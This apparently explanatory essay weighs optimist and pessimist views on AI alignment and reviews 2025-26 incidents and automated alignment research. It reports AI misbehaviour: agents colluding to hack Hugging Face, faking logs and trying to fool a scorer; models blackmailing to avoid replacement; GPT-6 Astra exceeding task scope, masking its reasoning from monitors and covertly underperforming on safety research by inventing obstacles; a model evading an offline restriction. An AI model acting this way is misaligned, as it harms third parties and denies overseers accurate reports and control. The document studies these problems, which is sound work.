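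He explained his reasons in a written conversation, Vals and davidad's *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*. About fourteen years ago he wasn't worried about AI, because he thought sophisticated minds would naturally come to value good things. When DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, he became convinced that a system could become a brilliant strategist without gaining any wisdom. Language models have brought him most of the way back to his earlier view.

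Dalrymple says that AI systems are probably "in the right basin". In a landscape of valleys, a basin is the set of starting points from which a ball would roll to the bottom of the same valley. Dalrymple accepts that today's models have serious flaws, but he thinks they are in a good basin, so they are likely to get better as they help to improve themselves.

Many pessimists think this basin is tiny, and Dalrymple agrees in the sense that it takes an enormous amount of information to pick out good values from all the goals a mind could have. It would be almost impossible for a developer to supply that information to a blank system through rewards alone. But human literature contains it, and a language model has absorbed that literature before anyone starts rewarding it for reaching goals. Dalrymple therefore thinks that a system trained from scratch purely by playing against itself, as AlphaZero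 was, could be a cold and amoral optimiser.

In *Dialogue*, a debate with Gabriel Alfour, he went further and said that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, models had "grokked" what it means to be good, meaning that they had grasped the idea itself and no longer just mirrored what people value. He admitted that models still often try to deceive their users, but he compared them to a student who understands calculus. Such a student still makes mistakes in an exam, but they differ from the mistakes of someone who doesn't understand it, and the student improves with practice.

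Alfour replied that neither humans nor AI systems have found any such general idea of goodness. People's moral judgement works fairly well close to everyday experience and fails badly outside it, and models give contradictory answers depending on the question's wording. This objection matters a lot because a superintelligence would make many of its decisions far outside everyday experience.

Dalrymple's evidence is also very hard for anyone else to use. He says that talking to models restored his confidence, and that someone with more than a thousand hours of experience can get a good sense of a new model in about two hours. Alfour worries that people who talk to models for that long also train themselves to think in the models' terms. By the time of Dalrymple's interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, his estimate had fallen below 5%, but he said he couldn't pass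 his evidence on and warned listeners not to change their minds because of his conviction. Anthropic's model Fable 5 illustrated the problem in its introduction to the episode. It agreed with Dalrymple on a moral question, then noted that it would have agreed whether it had grasped something real about goodness or had only learned to echo what wise-sounding people approve of.

Dalrymple's idea of a good outcome is also unusual. He thinks it would be a mistake for recognisably human institutions to stay in control of the far future. According to The Cognitive Revolution, he considers the gradual disempowerment of biological humans inevitable and not necessarily bad. His low estimate is for the risk of extinction. If wise AI systems ran the world and nobody could overrule them, he might call it a success, but under Christiano's definition it could be a takeover.

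Ivan Vendrov thinks Dalrymple understands the dangers of AI better than almost anyone, and called his recent writings "quite strange and under-discussed". It matters that someone who knows the pessimistic arguments so well no longer finds them convincing. But other people can check only his argument about information in human text, and that argument supports a good start much more strongly than a good finish.

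### Fixing each model before building the next

Even if training gives models some bad habits, developers may be able to find and remove them. Leike argues this in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). At the start of 2025 he was getting nervous because companies had begun to use much more reinforcement learning, and the first models trained this way cheated on coding tests, lied, and in experiments blackmailed people to avoid being replaced. Pessimists had predicted this sort of behavior. Leike wrote a memo to his colleagues about it, which he now says did not age well.

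Leike bases this judgement mostly on *automated auditing*. Researchers give an AI auditor a scenario, for instance one in which the model being tested will be shut down unless it harms somebody. The auditor tries to get the model to misbehave, and another AI system reads the whole exchange and grades it. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. Quite simple fixes made a large difference. Anthropic's researchers created new training examples to deal with blackmail and similar behaviour, and the rate of such behaviour has been close to zero since Sonnet 4.5.

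A model might score better because it has learned to recognise an audit. Leike's team looked for this by examining activity inside the models. They found a set of training data that made Opus 4.5 much more aware of tests and removed it. The final model was less aware of being tested and less misaligned. If it had been behaving well only because it recognised tests, one would expect it to look more misaligned. Leike concludes that test awareness has a small effect compared with the overall progress. He also calls auditing a very imperfect measure, and his evidence on test awareness covers only Anthropic's models.

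Garriga-Alonso thinks this process can continue indefinitely. When a bridge falls down, engineers use what they learn to build the next one, and he thinks AI developers can do the same. An aligned model can help people supervise a successor that is only slightly smarter. For most of its training, the successor will be less capable than its supervisor, so people can give it good values early and then preserve them. He compares this to a proof by induction, which shows that the first case is true and that each case makes the next one true. His first case is Claude 3 Opus, an older model with an unusually good character.

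A proof by induction is certain only if every step is certain. Suppose, for illustration, that each new generation has a 2% chance of introducing a serious fault. The chance that thirty generations pass without one is about 55%. But if developers notice and repair nine out of ten of these faults, the chance of having no unrepaired fault rises to about 94%. Garriga-Alonso's optimism depends much more on people's ability to find and repair faults than on each generation going perfectly.

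Researchers can practise spotting misalignment by deliberately creating small misaligned models, which they call *model organisms*, after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study. Because they put the fault in themselves, they can see which methods find it and which remove it. Hubinger values this work because it lets people test alignment methods repeatedly. It helps less with faults that nobody has thought to put into a model.

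Leike himself gives the best reply to his argument. He says people are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what models produce. They use that understanding to write training examples, check transcripts and decide whether a new method has worked. With a superhuman model, he says, they would be trying to raise a score on a test they couldn't look at and didn't fully trust. His team spent much of 2025 working on how to supervise models on hard tasks that have no clear right answer, and made little progress. Hubinger has the same worry about later models. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, told Transformer that basic methods for using AI to supervise AI had worked better than he expected, but that a lot will start to break down once models are far beyond human ability.

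Hubinger doubts that the steps between models will stay small. He thinks AI abilities grow exponentially, so each new model may surpass its supervisor by more than the last one did. Another researcher replied that one widely used index of AI ability has risen in roughly a straight line. The index can't settle this because it doesn't measure whether the weaker model can still judge the stronger one's work. Hubinger adds that Anthropic still relies heavily on people to catch alignment problems, so Garriga-Alonso's chain of models supervising models has not really begun.

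Leike's plan for the hard part is to build an AI system that is about as good as a human at alignment research, and trust it to do the rest. His results from 2025 are good evidence that developers can fix the faults they can see. They weaken the view that more reinforcement learning would quickly make models unmanageable, but do little to weaken the pessimists' claims about superhuman systems.

### Solvable, but not by itself

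Barak is more impressed than Leike by how far AI supervision has already gone. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026), he says that developers have arguably passed the point at which human supervision alone could keep models safe, but alignment has kept improving. He says models can monitor other models because they don't seem to scheme or collude very much. He thinks this may be the most important good news about AI safety so far, and that people need to keep checking that it's true. He warns that if models did become schemers, even measuring their alignment would be hard. Barak wrote this four months before a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

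Barak does not expect safety to take care of itself, though, because models are becoming better aligned as they get more capable, but not fast enough to match the growing harm that a failure could do. His *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* compares the problem to aviation. Only about one commercial flight in 16 million now has a fatal accident, but it took 50 years to reduce the death rate per kilometre by a factor of roughly a hundred, even though everyone involved had an excellent reason to make flying safe. AI developers won't have 50 years, and they can't measure success by anything as simple as whether a plane landed safely. Barak expects safety to come from many imperfect layers of protection rather than a single brilliant idea, and he wants developers to always devote a fixed and fairly large share of their computing power to it.

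Others who think alignment is possible agree that the outcome depends on effort. Greenblatt says the risk depends heavily on how hard people try. Russell thinks companies would have to make AI systems millions of times safer to meet the standards people expect of nuclear power stations, and that they won't do so without regulation. Barak is most worried by governments' inaction. He considers it perhaps the best argument for pausing AI development, but he doesn't think a pause is feasible or that governments would necessarily use the time well.

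Barak and Dalrymple are both hopeful, but they want to build quite different things. Barak wants AI systems to comply with detailed rules that people write, and to interpret unclear rules as a reasonable person would. He does not want a system to work out what is best for humanity and act on it. He accepts the drawback that such a system would not overrule its chain of command as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, when the Soviet officer judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm and did not pass it on as an attack. Dalrymple wants AI systems to be able to revise their values, even against their creators' opinions. Barak would see a model that did this as misaligned, whereas Dalrymple might see it as wise, so they could disagree about whether the same model is evidence of progress.

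### No sudden winner

Developers can learn from failures only if they survive them. Garriga-Alonso thinks they will, because no new model will be so far ahead that it could defeat everyone else. He gives three reasons: a leading model costs too much to train for anyone to build one unnoticed, a model improves fairly slowly during training, and progress from one model to the next has so far been very smooth. So if a new model were misaligned, people would already have others nearly as capable to use against it.

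Hubinger agrees that one new model is unlikely to be able to take over the world on its own. He is more worried that it could do so through its successors. Companies will probably use each model to help build the next one, and a misaligned model could quietly sabotage that research so that its successor shared its goals rather than those of the developers. It could leave the takeover to a more capable successor, by which time people might have handed AI systems much of the economy. The sabotage would not take elaborate plotting, since a model doing research could spoil an experiment with a very small change to the code.

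Smooth progress doesn't rule out a dangerous new ability either. Dalrymple put the chance that present AI systems would have a decisive advantage at 20 to 60% if they could also persuade 90% of people, within five minutes, to do almost anything. He put it at 5 to 15% if they could instead build their own robot factories. These are guesses about imaginary systems, but they show that even a strong optimist thinks a single ability could matter a great deal.

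Barak argues that humanity could survive a misaligned superintelligence even if nobody caught the fault early. He says the damage an agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. North Korea has dozens of nuclear weapons and might have ruled the world if it had been moved 200 years into the past. Today it is poor and isolated because other countries are far stronger. Barak thinks people would be doomed if a hostile superintelligence were the only one, but that many aligned ones could keep it in check, much as police and armies do with criminals and hostile states.

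To put this simply, let A be the computing power that hostile AI systems can use and D the computing power that people and aligned systems devote to defence. If defending against an attack takes k times as much computing power as launching it, people are safe as long as:

D > k × A

Barak accepts that nobody knows k, but doesn't think it is infinite. He also expects that if aligned systems are well ahead, they will discover dangerous technologies first, which would give people time to prepare.

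One commenter on Barak's essay points out that k could vary widely between technologies. Superintelligent systems might produce a century of technological progress in five years, and people would need to defend themselves in time against every new weapon that resulted. A defence can be possible in principle but still out of reach, as stopping an asteroid would have been in 1825. Barak responds that he is not promising safety, and is imagining hostile systems as badly outmatched as North Korea is by the United States.

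It's also unclear why most systems would be aligned. Companies train their models in similar ways and can run millions of copies of each one. If the usual methods fail on superhuman systems, they may fail on most of them at once, and D would then be small. Barak's argument is a good reason to think that humanity could survive a few bad systems among many good ones, but it is much less reassuring if alignment has failed in general.

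### Muddling through

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, agrees with many pessimists that people will probably handle AI badly, but he doesn't think this makes disaster certain. He began making this case in 2022, when language models were much weaker.

Karnofsky's *High-level hopes for AI alignment* starts with a story by Ajeya Cotra. An eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. Some candidates really want to help, some will say whatever pleases the child, and some want to steal the money. The child isn't clever enough to tell them apart in an interview. Karnofsky suggests three ways the child, or humanity, might succeed anyway.

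Like the child in the analogy reading minds, people might look inside a model to see whether it believes what it says and what it is trying to achieve. Even a crude version of this could give them an early warning. As with Goodfire's probes, developers who punished what they found might teach models to hide it, but Karnofsky guessed that internal activity would be harder for a model to fake than behaviour.

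The child could also hire someone for a very limited job. Similarly, developers could train a model to write the code that a particular human would write, rather than whatever code best achieves some goal. This would leave less room for dangerous surprises, and a team of such models might still do a lot of useful work. But models without these limits would eventually be more powerful, so developers would have to resist using them.

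AI systems could also criticise and supervise each other, so that people would have to verify only fairly simple claims. This could fail if the systems colluded against people.

Karnofsky later described how all this might be enough even if the AI safety field stopped growing and made no surprising discoveries. The first systems with roughly human abilities might happen not to have ambitious goals, because they would have learned mostly by imitating human text. Companies could then add fairly obvious precautions, such as rewarding AI watchdogs for finding dangers in other systems and having people investigate a random sample of the watchdogs' claims in depth. If this worked even moderately well, most of the AI systems in use would be aligned. People could use that advantage to set standards and monitor for bad systems, which would keep them rare.

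He compared these precautions to a mosquito net with large holes, which is obviously poor protection but might still keep someone from getting malaria. He put the chance that this sort of luck would prevent a takeover at above 10%, and meant it as a reason to work harder, since mending any hole improves the odds.

Events since then have both supported and weakened this story. Anthropic's automated auditing closely resembles the AI watchdogs Karnofsky imagined, and Leike says it has been useful. But Karnofsky was hopeful about the first human-level systems partly because models at the time had received very little reinforcement learning. He guessed that this would change for the worse, and companies have since scaled up reinforcement learning a great deal. One commenter also thought Karnofsky was wrong to treat a good outcome as the default if nothing goes badly wrong. People who invent powerful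 technologies, such as social media, have rarely shown much foresight about their effects, and the commenter thinks a good future would require people to become much better at steering.

*Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), by the blogger Scott Alexander, argues that an AI system able to kill everyone would have to be extraordinarily capable, because it would need to invent terrible weapons in secret while people tried to stop it. Before anyone builds such a system, there should be many generations of AI that are as clever as the greatest human scientists but not clever enough to kill everyone. People should be able to get useful work out of these intermediate systems, even if they aren't perfectly aligned.

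Alexander expected AI systems able to prevent a catastrophe to arrive before one able to cause it. These earlier systems might help solve alignment. They might fail in ways that teach people how to fix the next generation, or that frighten governments into slowing down. They might also take away a hostile system's opportunities. If they warned that a certain virus could be turned into a superweapon, for instance, millions of AI systems could work on vaccines before a hostile system could use it. They could work openly, with plenty of computing power and human help, while the hostile system had to hide.

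The same story goes badly if some of the helpers are sleeper agents, which behave well only until they have a good chance to act. If people asked such a system to solve alignment, it might give them a convincing but wrong answer. If they asked for protection against later systems, they would be relying on helpers that were secretly working against them.

Alexander lists several factors that would determine which of the two versions happens. It would help if AI systems became brilliant well before they developed consistent long-term goals, since a system with muddled goals would make a poor spy. It would also help if misaligned systems had different goals and struggled to plot together secretly. Finally, it would help if superweapons were hard to build, because an easy one would leave little time between the first useful AI helpers and the first system that could kill everyone.

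Success may depend most on whether people can check the AI helpers' work. It took Newton to invent calculus, but many schoolchildren can use it and see that it gives the right answers. If a solution to alignment is like that, people might be able to accept it even from a system they don't trust. Some tools would be easier to check than others. If an AI system offered a new way to read other models' thoughts, researchers could try it on models they already understood. But a wrong solution might also seem right, as Newton's theory of gravity did to almost everyone for two centuries until Einstein found the flaw.

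Alexander imagined systems as clever as human geniuses in the 2030s and systems that could kill everyone in the 2040s. That would give people about ten years to work with the helpful systems, catch some of the deceptive ones and test the answers they gave. If the forecasts of Kokotajlo's group are right, this period could be much shorter. Fast AI systems might still get a great deal done in a few months, but people would check their work no faster than before.

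## What do the models and incidents of 2025 and 2026 show?

Until recently, people argued about misaligned AI mostly with analogies and toy examples. They now also have records of how capable models behaved in developers' tests, one of which got badly out of control in July 2026.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. An agent is a model that carries out a long task by itself, using tools such as a web browser. Each agent had to break into a practice program through a specific security flaw and retrieve a secret code, called a flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of these tasks are impossible.

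OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, but some found a way to leave messages for the others, and about 1,200 ended up using a shared message board. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices for their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They counted over 70,000 messages and files, and found that about 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents broke into its servers on 11 July and had reached private code and database records by the next morning.

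The agents did all this to pass the test. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, and concluded that an automated scorer would read the records of their work and fail any agent that took a shortcut. They set out to fool this scorer, and hoped that data at Hugging Face would reveal how it worked. In July, 80,000 Hours had described the hack as a search for an answer key, but Wijk and colleagues think that understanding the scorer mattered more. OpenAI was not using such a scorer, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the flags they already had.

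Words like "concluded" and "hoped" describe the reasoning that the agents wrote down as they worked. Many wrote that the attack went beyond what OpenAI had asked of them, then joined in anyway. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes one of them as reasoning, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". As the attack gathered pace, more than 90% of the agents active on the board joined it. Wijk and colleagues also describe one agent that refused because it considered the attack malicious.

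Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help the rest. One was reluctant to run an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail, but seems to have gone ahead after another agent argued that the results would save hundreds of others. At least a fifth of the agents were clearly interested in tampering with the record of their own actions. About 7% of the records contained faked entries, though all the fakes the investigators found were small trials. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents aimed to deceive the automated scorer and did not mention deceiving people.

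The summary published with Christiano's lectures says the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover, since the agents ended up in control of the computers running their own test. It differed in that the agents did not come to see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. Christiano told BetaKit that the harm from this and similar incidents was "very small-scale".

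Pessimists can fairly cite the incident as strong support for their first premise, that training produces systems that chase scores. Nobody asked the agents to organise themselves, falsify records or break into another company; they did so because it looked useful. The incident also weakens one of the optimists' better arguments. Barak had been hopeful about using models to monitor other models because they did not seem to collude much, but in this incident hundreds of them colluded within days.

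Optimists can point out how unusual the circumstances were. Many of the agents had an impossible task, and OpenAI had deliberately switched off the filters that normally block hacking. About 95% of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. According to one researcher, OpenAI had also trained agents to collaborate in some situations, so they may have mistaken messages from other agents for legitimate instructions. Although the agents tried to falsify the record of their actions, they made no apparent attempt to disguise their reasoning, which the investigators could later read.

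The incident shows less about whether people could stop a determined group of agents. Most of the attack's coordinators stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because some outside process shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. The investigation also didn't cover two of the most important questions: how this behaviour arose in training, and whether the agents would have done something worse. Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account by one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that might be the last one people get.

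### Models that recognise tests

OpenAI had already been trying to train this kind of behaviour out of its models. In September 2025 it published a study with Apollo Research on *scheming*, which includes secretly breaking rules and deliberately doing badly in tests. In controlled tests, models from several developers sometimes acted covertly when given the opportunity. The researchers then tried having models read a set of safety principles and reason about them before acting. BrainAI Pro's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that this reduced covert actions about thirtyfold in some models.

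A thirtyfold reduction from an early attempt is encouraging. But the models had also become more aware that researchers were testing them, and some changed their behaviour as a result. According to Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment*, OpenAI warned that trying to train out scheming can teach a model to scheme more carefully. So the researchers could not tell how much of the improvement would remain outside tests.

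The more often models recognise tests, the more this matters. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and misbehaves 5% of the time otherwise. If it recognises 41% of tests, its developers will measure a rate of about 3%, which is too low but still useful. If it recognises 95% of them, they will measure 0.25%, a twentieth of the true rate.

The 41% comes from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. Forkast reports that when Apollo tested Astra at high reasoning effort, the model showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples. The true share may be higher. Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that Astra also recognises tests without writing about it. Two months later, his *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* noted that OpenAI had found more signs of test awareness in the next version.

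Models can also learn about tests by reading about them. Großmann cites an experiment in which researchers trained models on texts describing how safety evaluations work. The models then refused more harmful requests on safety benchmarks, even though the texts did not teach them to be safer. *OpenAI’s Astra alignment claims are dubious* points out that one of OpenAI's tests came from a paper published before Astra's training data ended. Astra might therefore have learned that researchers like to see readable reasoning, though the critique admits that this is speculation.

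This does not mean that models fake every good test result. Opus 4.5 behaved better after Leike's team made it less aware of tests. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so even though they recognised that they were in a test and expected a strict scorer to read their records. Recognising a test therefore tends to make a model do whatever it expects the test to reward, which is not always good behaviour.

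### Reasoning that is harder to read

Wijk and colleagues could explain the Hugging Face attack because the agents had written down what they were thinking. OpenAI announced in September that it could rely less on such written reasoning with its next model, Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at controlling its chain of thought, and less likely to write anything incriminating there.

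Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that OpenAI used more than 13,000 tasks to measure whether models could change how they wrote their reasoning when told to. For reasoning of moderate length, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1%, and the earlier GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%. OpenAI wants these rates to be low, because a model that cannot control its written reasoning will find it hard to mislead people with it. When researchers told Astra that someone was monitoring its reasoning, it sometimes wrote much less. In some simulated attacks, it acted without writing any reasoning.

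Most of these tests show how well Astra can evade monitoring when people tell it to, not that it would try to do so unprompted. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides messages inside innocent-looking reasoning, and *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* (Bensinger, 2026) reports that the model cannot yet consistently disguise its methods on more complicated problems. This limit gives optimists some comfort, since a plot to do serious damage would probably require complicated reasoning.

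OpenAI also says that Astra is better aligned than Sol. It ran both models on more than 54,000 of its own programming tasks, and its monitors flagged serious misbehaviour about half as often in Astra. The difficulty is that the number of flags depends on two things:

flags = cases of misbehaviour × share of cases that the monitor catches

If a monitor caught 90% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 45% of Astra's, the flags would halve even if Astra behaved no better. There is no evidence that the share caught fell that far. OpenAI's monitors check a model's actions as well as its writing, and Forkast reports that Astra's actions alone gave monitors more information than Sol's had. At least some of the improvement is probably real, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much.

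The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra hacking tasks in a simulated environment to see whether it would attack third parties outside the task. According to Financial Express, Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which the institute tested less. Astra often noted the task's limits in its reasoning, then went past them. The rate fell substantially when the researchers told Astra that anything they had not listed was off limits.

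Optimists will notice that a single clear instruction helped a lot. Pessimists will reply that a human security tester who had agreed to examine one company would not need to be told to leave the others alone. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than Sol did, but in a government's tests of much the same behaviour, Astra did worse than Sol. The tests differed, so each result may be right for the situations it covered.

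### Faults that monitors missed

Transformer reports that when OpenAI released Astra, it admitted that if the model deliberately did badly in a test and hid this, the company would "likely be unable to catch it". Soon afterwards, OpenAI's researchers found something similar, which Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. When Astra worked on safety research, it sometimes added needless steps, abandoned solutions that worked, or reported obstacles that did not exist. In most of these sessions, its notes contained no obvious decision to do badly, and the monitors did not flag it as misaligned.

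To check this, the researchers wrote pairs of matching coding tasks, one presented as safety research and the other as work to make AI more capable. They graded the results against a hidden list of requirements. Astra met about 16% of the requirements in the capability version and about 10% in the safety version, a gap that Sol had not shown.

Nate Soares of MIRI said that surprises like this show that developers don't know what is going on inside their models, and that it is time to back off. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said there was no evidence that Astra was acting strategically. He suggested that it may have treated the tasks as dubious but avoided refusing openly, perhaps because safety research often involves getting models to misbehave. Telling Astra to be careful increased the gap by half, which fits his explanation.

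Even if the milder explanation is right, developers have a problem, because a model can do harm out of misplaced caution as well as ambition. These researchers noticed only because the work was obviously poor. If they had been unable to judge its quality, they might have blamed the difficulty of the task.

The next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November and did not reverse the trend. Mowshowitz reports that it scored about the same as the earlier Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles from reports on its work. In some tests it was also better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning. He argues that if tests become more misleading with each model, equal scores mean that developers are losing ground. He also suspects that the model deliberately underperformed in tests of biological knowledge, where OpenAI measured little progress and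 an outside group, Sequitur Research, found a lot. But the results may differ only because the two organizations asked different questions.

Monitoring still catches some misbehaviour. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model in training that was supposed to be offline got around a restriction and contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised the alarm after 15 minutes. OpenAI then took about two and a half hours to stop the training run, and then paused other work on its most capable models. The alarm worked well, but a system that works much faster than a person can do a lot in two and a half hours.

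### A "low" risk rating

Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low" for its latest model, Claude Opus 5.5, in the system card, the safety document it published with the model in September 2026. Anthropic knows more about its models than anyone outside does, and the rating fits Leike's account of steady improvement from one Claude model to the next. An optimist can reasonably take it as evidence that people can build a very capable model in 2026 without much danger that it will turn on them.

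It is much weaker evidence that alignment is nearly solved. The risk from a model depends on its abilities and the precautions around it as well as its goals. A model with quite bad goals could pose little risk if it were too weak to achieve them or if people watched it closely. The same goals would be far more dangerous in a successor that was stronger and harder to watch.

A claim that a risk is "low" is also hard to prove wrong. A model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year would get through the year without one 99% of the time. A model with a 10% chance, which most people would not call low, would still do so 90% of the time. A year without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence about which number was right.

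### Developers as their own examiners

Anthropic wrote its own rating, and OpenAI did most of the tests on Astra. Both companies would lose money if their models failed, but that doesn't make their results false. OpenAI reported publicly that its model did worse on safety research. In September it shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its tests showed that the model sometimes went ahead without permission and misreported what it had done. Still, the companies choose which tests to run and how much to reveal, and outsiders can seldom repeat the tests.

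AI developers have faced some outside checks. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. Apollo and the UK institute test models before or around their release. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI and saw over a thousand records of the agents' work, but they could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report. Before that report came out, METR had called for fuller investigations that would trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether a developer's fixes address the cause. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, such investigations could take weeks or months.

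Pessimists had predicted that people would one day have to rely on AI systems to judge other AI systems, and the independent investigators of the attack already had to. The three of them had far too much material to read, so they had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis, at a cost of roughly $400,000. Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught it making mistakes and accepting the attackers' point of view too readily, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them.

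The tests are often artificial. In the UK institute's experiment no real computer was at risk, and a model that suspected this might have acted differently. Tests also tend to examine one model at a time, but the agents on the message board did things together that the investigators doubt any of them could have done alone. Großmann argues that systems that behave well individually can still behave badly as a group, which tests of individual models would miss.

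Tests can also miss rare failures. If none of the 54,000 programming tasks had gone seriously wrong, developers could be 95% confident that the true rate of serious failures was below about one in 18,000. But if customers gave the model a million tasks a day, there could still be around 55 serious failures daily, even if those tasks were just like the ones in the test.

### What carries over to stronger systems

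None of the models described here is superhuman in general, although some are better than almost anyone at particular tasks. Irving's phase shift still lies ahead, so good results from present models are weak evidence about superhuman ones. Großmann supports this more formally with results from computer science, which show that no finite number of observations can generally certify how a system will behave across an unlimited range of situations. These are worst-case results, so they do not show that any particular system is unsafe, but they do mean that developers need some reason besides past good behaviour to expect it to continue.

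Bad results in current models are a better guide to stronger models than good results are. The Hugging Face attack showed that present training methods can produce agents that knowingly break rules and help each other do it. Developers who train stronger models in much the same way should expect the same tendency unless they find its cause. They may well do so, as Anthropic did with blackmail. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters at Astra's launch that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment", according to Bensinger.

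The trends at OpenAI support him. Over three models, the ability to control written reasoning rose from 1.7% to 16.1% and then 60.9%, and the rate of out-of-scope attacks in the UK institute's test rose from zero to 6.3% and then 29.2%. This is a short trend from one company, and OpenAI could train its next model differently. But both the ability and the behavior would make a stronger system hard to supervise, and both increased while the company's own alignment scores were improving.

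The evidence cannot show whether stronger systems would aim to take over. The Hugging Face agents were trying to pass a test, and nobody has seen a model in real use take either of the two steps that Christiano found missing. This fits both the view that models do not develop such goals and the view that they will develop them only once trained on longer, more open-ended tasks.

The record of 2025 and 2026 counts against Yudkowsky's fear that the first serious failure will also be the last. The Hugging Face agents acted long before they could have defeated anyone, they left over a million entries on a message board, and people had time to study what they did. But today's models may be giving warnings that later ones won't, because a system with longer-term goals would have a reason to be patient, unlike agents that care only about a test ending in a few days.

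## Can AI systems do the alignment research fast enough?

Leike and Christiano both think people will need help with the hardest part of alignment, and they hope to get it from AI. In *automated alignment research*, AI systems do most of the alignment research. Many developers rely on this idea because the same progress that makes AI dangerous sooner would also give them more and better safety researchers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines whether language models could help to align themselves, and the company has published two experiments on the question.

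### One generation at a time

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) set out a simple version of the plan in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Developers start with AI agents that can write code, run experiments and design tests about as well as people can. Once satisfied that these agents are not scheming, the developers put many copies to work alongside human researchers on aligning the next, slightly more capable generation. All this research feeds into one estimate of how likely the new agents are to be scheming. If the estimate is low enough, the developers release the new agents, which start work on aligning the generation after that. People hand over more of the research each time, until the agents do all of it better than people can.

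The plan fails at the start if the first agents aren't trustworthy, because they could sabotage the research and pass their own goals on to their successors. Agents could also cause trouble without plotting. If a model underperformed throughout its alignment work, as GPT-6 Astra did on OpenAI's safety research tasks, people might conclude that alignment was very hard.

Honest agents might also fail to find a solution, but developers would at least know that and could stop if they were willing to. Bowkis and colleagues, who include Irving, worry more about research that looks convincing but is wrong, because developers would then release a misaligned system believing it was safe. Even correct research would come too late if capability research produced a dangerous system first.

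### Ten failures that researchers can measure

Some of the best evidence for the plan comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They had copies of Claude Opus 4.8 try to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of other models:

- agreeing with a user's false belief
- giving in to jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to answer harmful requests
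- obeying instructions hidden in a document or web page
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- revealing private information
- reward hacking
- answering confidently instead of admitting uncertainty.

For each failure, four agents surveyed the existing research, and then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of the five proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper and submitted the code to an AI reviewer. If the reviewer approved, the agent trained a small model for about half an hour and received the model's scores on three to five benchmarks. The agent then shared the results with the others and tried again. The agents never saw the test questions and were not allowed to train the small model to copy a more capable one.

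According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect one. They also worked on a benchmark that the agents didn't know about and on models up to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, they helped with almost every failure.

The researchers also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

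Chen and colleagues say this is not a direct comparison, mainly because the people couldn't test their ideas and improve them. This mattered a lot because a method scored zero if it failed to improve even one of the benchmarks, or if it made the model noticeably less capable. An agent that scored zero could change its method and try again half an hour later, but a person could not. On three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the capability check scored above zero.

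The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. If 150 equally good methods each got a score with a typical random error of two points, the highest score would be about five points too high. In one of Anthropic's headline results, on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%, but the human figure is an average across their ideas. The agents' method did only 20% better than the best human idea.

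Based on this result, Chen and colleagues propose that people choose what to measure, agents search for promising methods at about $4 an hour, and people refine what the agents find. The study supports this fairly well. Giving the agents a human researcher's idea to start from didn't improve their results, so they may need little guidance on problems like these. But the agents began by reading published research, and 98% of their methods for reducing sycophancy used a single published technique. A problem with no known promising approach would be a much harder test.

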